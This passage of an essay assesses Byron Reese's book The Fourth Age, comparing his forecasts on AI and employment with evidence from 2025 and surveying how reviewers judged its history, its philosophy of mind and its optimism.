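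Reese expects robots to take none of the jobs, in the sense that there will be no lasting shortage of work, but he doesn't think every existing job is safe. He told El Koubi that, by his own estimate, about half of all jobs disappear every 50 years, while the US generally keeps full employment.

Reese explains this with a chain of job changes. Suppose a robot replaces a warehouse worker just as the economy needs one more geneticist. The warehouse worker can't do that job, but a college biology professor can. A high school teacher then takes the professor's job, a substitute teacher takes the high school job, and the warehouse worker becomes a substitute teacher, so everyone gets a promotion. For Reese, the question is whether everyone can do a job slightly harder than their current one, and he "emphatically" believes that they can.

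This works only if a new job appears for each one lost, and if everyone in the chain can get the qualifications and afford to wait. Research by the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan gives reason to doubt that. They found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1980s still earned about 25 percent less several years later than they otherwise would have. Reese concedes part of the point, telling El Koubi that the process is "very disorienting" and that a checkout worker who serves twice as many customers with new software won't get twice the pay, because "whoever owns the technology generally gets to pocket the increases."

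### Is AI like farming or like electricity?

The following objection and the reply to it are outside analysis, since neither Reese nor these interviewers raise the problem. Reese has to treat AI as a bigger change than steam or electricity to justify a fourth age, since neither of those gets an age in his scheme. But he predicts plenty of jobs on the grounds that new technologies probably won't be different enough "in nature" to break the pattern of the last two hundred years. He told Hall that automation didn't seem any more disruptive than electricity or the assembly line.

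Those two hundred years all fall within the third age. If AI starts a new age, as agriculture did, they are the wrong evidence for predicting its effect on work. The earlier changes of age are also less comforting, since by Reese's own account farming brought slavery and aristocracy as well as wealth.

The historical record is less smooth than Reese suggests. Frey and Osborne cite the economic historian Robert Allen, who found that British real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew, though other historians they cite found that wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Reese also told Hall that US unemployment had stayed between 5 and 10 percent for 250 years, apart from the Depression. Nobody measured unemployment for most of that time, and economists later estimated that it was above 10 percent for several years in the 1890s.

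Reese's best reply is that a new age changes people's work without eliminating it. Farming ended foraging as a way of life for most people, but farmers had plenty of work, and cities created work for potters, priests and scribes. People kept wanting more than they had, so whenever they outsourced one function, they found uses for the others. On this view, work has survived the changes between ages as well as the smaller ones within them, and the last two hundred years are just the best-measured part of a long pattern. Reese could add that he is forecasting a few decades, whereas his ages last thousands of years.

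I think this reply works for the near future but is weaker in the long term, because in each earlier age people could move into work that needed thought, and Reese says they will now outsource thought. If they outsource most of it, the old pattern may not continue. The pattern will probably continue if they outsource only a little, but then AI looks more like electricity, and there is less reason to give it an age of its own.

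### What has happened since

Employment evidence from 2025 fits Reese's forecast better than a forecast of mass job loss, except perhaps for young workers. In October 2025, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab reported no clear disruption in the mix of US occupations in the almost three years since ChatGPT's release. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of Danish workers with official pay records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours.

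More worryingly, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by about 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. It is hard to prove that AI caused the drop, but if it did, Reese's ladder has a problem, because people have to start on the bottom rungs. All three studies are early, and AI models have become much more capable since.

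Reese's predictions have held up best for physical work. He told Johnson that jobs that involve moving around, such as plumbing or electrical work, are "virtually impossible to automate." When the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* describes a debate at a conference in China over whether humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050. Most of the thousands of robotics engineers there voted no before the debate, and even more did afterward. Driving is an exception, since Waymo's driverless taxis were already giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in 2025.

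His expectations about mental work have held up much less well. He told Johnson that computers can handle only what someone has explicitly programmed them to handle, and he counted creative work and work that needs empathy among the hardest to automate. Frey and Osborne also thought originality would protect people, and gave writers a 4 percent risk of automation and mathematicians 5 percent. Language models now do some of the work of both, though nobody programmed them separately for each task. In the pizza restaurant, a current model with a camera could probably recognize the maggots and the choking customer, and mopping the floor would be harder.

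This breadth makes narrow AI and AGI hard to tell apart now. Reese told Hall that nobody asks a spam filter what to have for dinner, but people now ask a single program about dinner, a contract and a bug in their code. He told This Anthro Life that until recently he had never found a chatbot that could answer his opening question, whether a nickel or the sun is bigger, but any current chatbot can answer it. Such a model isn't narrow in Reese's sense. Its abilities are still uneven, so whether it counts as AGI depends on the threshold one uses.

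Reese expected broad ability to come only with a machine that matched a person, so he thought AI's effect on jobs depended on whether people are machines. But a model can be broad enough to do much of an office job even though that question has not been settled.

### Poverty and war

Reese's hopes go well beyond employment. He told Johnson that AI and robots could raise productivity enough to bring "hyper-abundance," with more than enough for everyone, and that people alive now are probably the first who could achieve it. *The Fourth Age* also discusses the future of warfare, and in the subtitle of his 2013 book *Infinite Progress*, Reese promises that the internet and technology will end ignorance, disease, poverty, hunger and war. Greater productivity would make it easier to end poverty, but the owners of the technology might keep most of the gains, as in Reese's example of the checkout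 software. The claim about ending war is harder to support, since some of the richest and most industrialized countries of their time fought the two world wars.

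## How reviewers received the book

Most reviewers liked *The Fourth Age*, though usually more for its questions about minds and machines than for its history. Several repeated the four ages without asking whether the scheme was right, and only one examined it in any detail.

### The four ages

The critic for Manhattan Book Review (September 2018) enjoyed the philosophy and learned "quite a bit" about AI, but saw one notable drawback, "the sometime-oversimplification of history and its relationship to technology." The critic gives no examples, but the evidence on fire, brain growth and early cities provides several, so the complaint is fair.

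The most detailed criticism comes from Osman (2021), in *Könyv- és folyóiratszemle*, the book review section of a Hungarian intellectual property journal. Osman found the book splendid entertainment, but thought Reese knew too little in places about human evolution and cultural history, and sometimes cared more about being gripping than being exact.

Osman's best objection is to Reese's decision not to give printing its own age. Reese thinks printing only made an existing activity cheaper and more efficient. Osman replies that it was a change in kind, because it put books in the hands of ordinary people and soon created the press. Reese's own account of science also undermines his position. He writes that modern science had to wait for reliable, affordable printing, because scientists need to share results that others can check and build on, and he gives science much of the credit for the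 technology that led to robots. If that's right, printing did far more than cut the price of books. Reese could answer that printing only extended what writing had begun, but early computers mostly made arithmetic cheaper, and he thinks they led to something new.

Osman also thinks "invention" is the wrong word for writing, which developed gradually, as Reese's own account shows. A slow development is hard to fit into a history of sudden steps. Osman finds it more plausible that people's growing need to cooperate and communicate drove the development of both speech and the brain. Reese says that Leonardo da Vinci could easily have understood the plans for a biplane, but Osman doubts that Leonardo would have understood the engine.

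In *Ciclo della vita o delle macchine?*, Riccardo Manzotti (2019), an Italian philosopher who works on consciousness, compares Reese's approach to that of the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He sets aside the question of whether such all-embracing schemes can explain complicated historical processes. He sounds doubtful, but doesn't argue the point.

Other reviewers found the ages useful. *The Fourth Age by Byron Reese* (2018), a post on the blog Eponymous Pickle by someone who had worked with AI for decades, praises the structure for helping readers think about how people lived in each period. The futurist Frank Diana "completely" agrees with Reese's general thesis, though he supports the forecast much more than the history. In Diana's own scheme the coming change is the third, and agriculture is the only past change it shares with Reese's list. He doesn't seem to mind the difference, and tells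 readers that the changes are coming whichever way they count.

A harsher complaint appears on the Goodreads page for the Italian edition, *La quarta era*, which also carries reviews by readers of the English one. One reader calls it embarrassing that Reese never mentions Alvin Toffler, whose *The Third Wave* (1980) also divided history by technology. Toffler's waves were farming, industry and the information economy, so Reese's list isn't a copy of his. The idea is much older than either book. In *Ancient Society* (1877), the anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan marked the stages of human progress by fire, the domestication of animals and writing, among other things.

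### A book about belief

AI and Faith, a group that brings religious perspectives to debates about AI, published a review that treats the history as little more than a frame. The reviewer writes that after introducing the ages, Reese "heads off in an unexpected direction" and shows that people's predictions about AI come mainly from what they already believe about life and the universe.

The table of contents mostly supports this reading. According to Texas A&M University's library catalog, part one has one chapter on each age and ends with a chapter called "Three big questions." The next two parts cover narrow AI and AGI. Osman lists the other two, on conscious computers and on the road ahead, and the last chapter is called "The Fifth Age." The book opens with history and returns to it at the end, but most of the pages in between are about machines and minds. The history still matters to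 the argument, because without the earlier ages Reese would have no reason to call AI the start of a fourth.

Osman doubts the claim about belief, asking whether experts can be guided by anything other than convictions based on knowledge and experience. But in the same passage he says that the idea of people as machines goes back to the Enlightenment, when almost nobody knew how the body worked, which makes it sound more like the kind of belief Reese has in mind. Osman also wonders whether people who warn about AI fear the machines or other people who will use them for their own ends. The second possibility is a problem for Reese's explanation, because someone can worry about misuse whatever they think humans are.

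The AI and Faith reviewer concludes that materialism, which Reese calls monism, is "just as much a matter of faith as any other" view. This claim has some merit, since nobody has proved that matter is all there is. *AI Generations* (2025) points out that neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and philosophers have no universally accepted definition or theory of consciousness. Materialists have to trust that a physical explanation will eventually come.

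Whether the mind is purely physical is an open question, but the evidence does not favor every answer equally. Anesthetics switch consciousness off, a stroke can take away the ability to recognize faces, and physicists have found no special force at work in the brain, all of which a materialist would expect. Dualists can account for these findings only by adding to their theory that the mind works through the brain. They also have a strong point, which is that none of these findings explains why there is any experience at all.

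Researchers also study parts of the question as ordinary science. *Consciousness in Humanoid Robots*, an editorial introducing 13 contributions, describes designs for robot minds and some first attempts to build them, and calls for closer ties with research on consciousness in living things. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an experiment in *Nature* that tested two leading theories of consciousness. Supporters of the theories had agreed in advance on what recordings of people's brains should show, and the results contradicted some predictions of both. Experiments like this can provide evidence against a particular theory, but they can't show whether anything exists besides matter.

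The reviewer adds that most of the world finds materialism unconvincing, apparently relying on Reese's estimate that 75 percent of people believe in God. But whether people believe in God is a different question from whether they accept materialism. Reese allows for atheist dualists, and some Christian philosophers, such as Peter van Inwagen, think that people are entirely physical. A majority can also be wrong about what minds are made of.

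Manzotti thinks the discussion of mind and self is perhaps the book's weakest part, because Reese doesn't go deeply into the research on it by neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers. One Goodreads reader's notes list eight theories of consciousness from the book, including that consciousness emerges from simpler parts, that it depends on quantum physics, that everything has some of it, and that it is spiritual. With so many theories in a book for general readers, it isn't surprising that a specialist wanted more on each.

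### Doom or optimism

Reviewers disagreed most about the book's mood. In a short notice that the Star Tribune reprinted, the New York Times reviewer found the book "entertaining and engaging" though "not a light read," and wrote that Reese "makes the possibility of impending doom quite palpable." The book's publisher, Simon & Schuster, quotes the praise on its page but omits the remark about doom. The same page quotes Booklist, a magazine for librarians, as calling the book "timely, highly informative, and certainly optimistic."

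These two judgments can be reconciled because the Times reviewer was writing about a possibility, and Reese can describe a disaster vividly while still expecting things to turn out well. In the preface, which Osman quotes, Reese says he doesn't deliberately hide his opinions but considers them of little importance to the reader. This is less strict than his later description of a book that never tells what he believes, and it allows for both the frightening scenarios and his own hopes.

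The reviewer for Popular Electronics (May 2018) called Reese's outlook "appropriately optimistic (and decidedly not techno-utopian)." This reasonably describes the chapters on jobs, where Reese expects disruption but no lasting shortage of work, but it doesn't fit the ending. In a closing passage that one Goodreads reader quoted, Reese writes that if everyone has safety, good health and real opportunity, "the last vestiges of our savagery and greed" will gradually vanish. Another reader said the book ends with a world where AI has all but banished poverty, disease, ignorance, war and death, and that Reese hardly proves this will happen. A third compared his enthusiasm to that of *Star Trek* creator Gene Roddenberry and asked whether Reese had read "the middle three parts of his own book."

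Reviewers disagreed about the book's mood, depending on which parts made the stronger impression on them. The middle parts raise the prospects of lost jobs, robots at war and an AGI beyond human control, while the last part is about how good life could become. By November 2024, one Czech reader thought that Reese's claim that war was no longer a threat, because nobody profits from it, had aged badly.

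The Popular Electronics review also ends by directing readers to a quiz about their job prospects on the website of Gigaom, the company Reese ran. The reviewer may still be sincere, but the review is less independent than those in the Times and Manhattan Book Review.

### Missing references and detail

The Eponymous Pickle blogger recommended the book to readers and their "non-technical manager," but complained that it has "no details and no references" and that Reese is sometimes "a bit too glib." He suggested that anyone who wanted more depth read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's much more technical book about the dangers of advanced AI. He liked Reese's use of interviews with people who work on AI, since so much of the subject is opinion and prediction.

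Manzotti makes almost the opposite complaint about technical detail. He thinks that Reese, like the other author he reviews, feels obliged to explain topics such as machine learning and writes passages that give readers the illusion of understanding. On this view, a partial explanation is worse than none. The complaint is hard to assess because his review doesn't quote any of the passages.

The lack of references is the more serious problem. One Goodreads reader gave the book two out of ten, partly because it relies on so many other people's work but has no bibliography. Another praised it as "so well researched." Readers have no easy way to tell who is right. For example, Reese gets the method of the OECD's study of automation backwards, and a reader without a reference to the study is unlikely to notice.

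Ordinary readers mostly liked the book anyway. Of 1,051 ratings on Goodreads, about 75 percent were four or five stars and under 6 percent were one or two. People who choose a book about AI and then rate it aren't a typical audience, and one enthusiastic reviewer disclosed that a Gigaom representative had offered her a free copy. Even some critical readers thought it worked as an introduction. One said people who already knew the subject would find little new in it, which fits Manzotti's view that it is a simple and informative overview. The book-summary service getAbstract recommended it to anyone interested in the human future "as long as you don't expect easy answers."

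### The endorsements

Simon & Schuster also prints praise from two businessmen. John Mackey, co-founder of the grocery chain Whole Foods Market, says Reese teaches readers how to think about AI rather than what to think, and that anyone who reads only one book about the AI revolution should read this one. Bob Metcalfe, who invented the Ethernet networking standard and founded 3Com, praises Reese's clear language and calls him an optimist.

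The lack of criticism in Metcalfe's and Mackey's endorsements means little, because publishers print endorsements to sell books. Metcalfe knows a great deal about computer networks, but neither he nor Mackey is known for work on AI or early history. Mackey's endorsement doesn't mention the four ages, and Metcalfe says only that Reese uses 100,000 years of history as a guide.

### Reviews that are missing

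Searches found no reviews in Kirkus, Publishers Weekly or Library Journal, and only six words from Booklist, on the publisher's page. Librarians and booksellers use these magazines to decide what to order. Publishers Weekly did review *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark's book on AI, calling it an "exhilarating, demoralizing primer." In Library Journal, *The Silicon Standard* (Steagall, 2018) covered AI books by Tegmark, Amir Husain and Toby Walsh. It appeared on April 1, about three weeks before Reese's book came out, which may be why it didn't include his.

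Searches of arXiv, PubMed (a medical database) and LessWrong (a forum where many AI safety researchers write) found no response to the book. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a paper on robot behavior, mentions the book only in a list of more than 800 works. The searches didn't cover most academic journals, particularly in history and philosophy, so a scholarly review may well exist.

Without such reviews, we cannot say how archaeologists or historians judged the four ages, though none of the reviewers above disputed Reese's dates. The lack of reviews by AI safety researchers matters for a different reason, because many of them would probably reject Reese's account of why experts disagree. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger comes from a machine's competence at pursuing the wrong goal, whether or not the machine is conscious. Someone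 who accepts that argument can fear AI without deciding whether people are machines.
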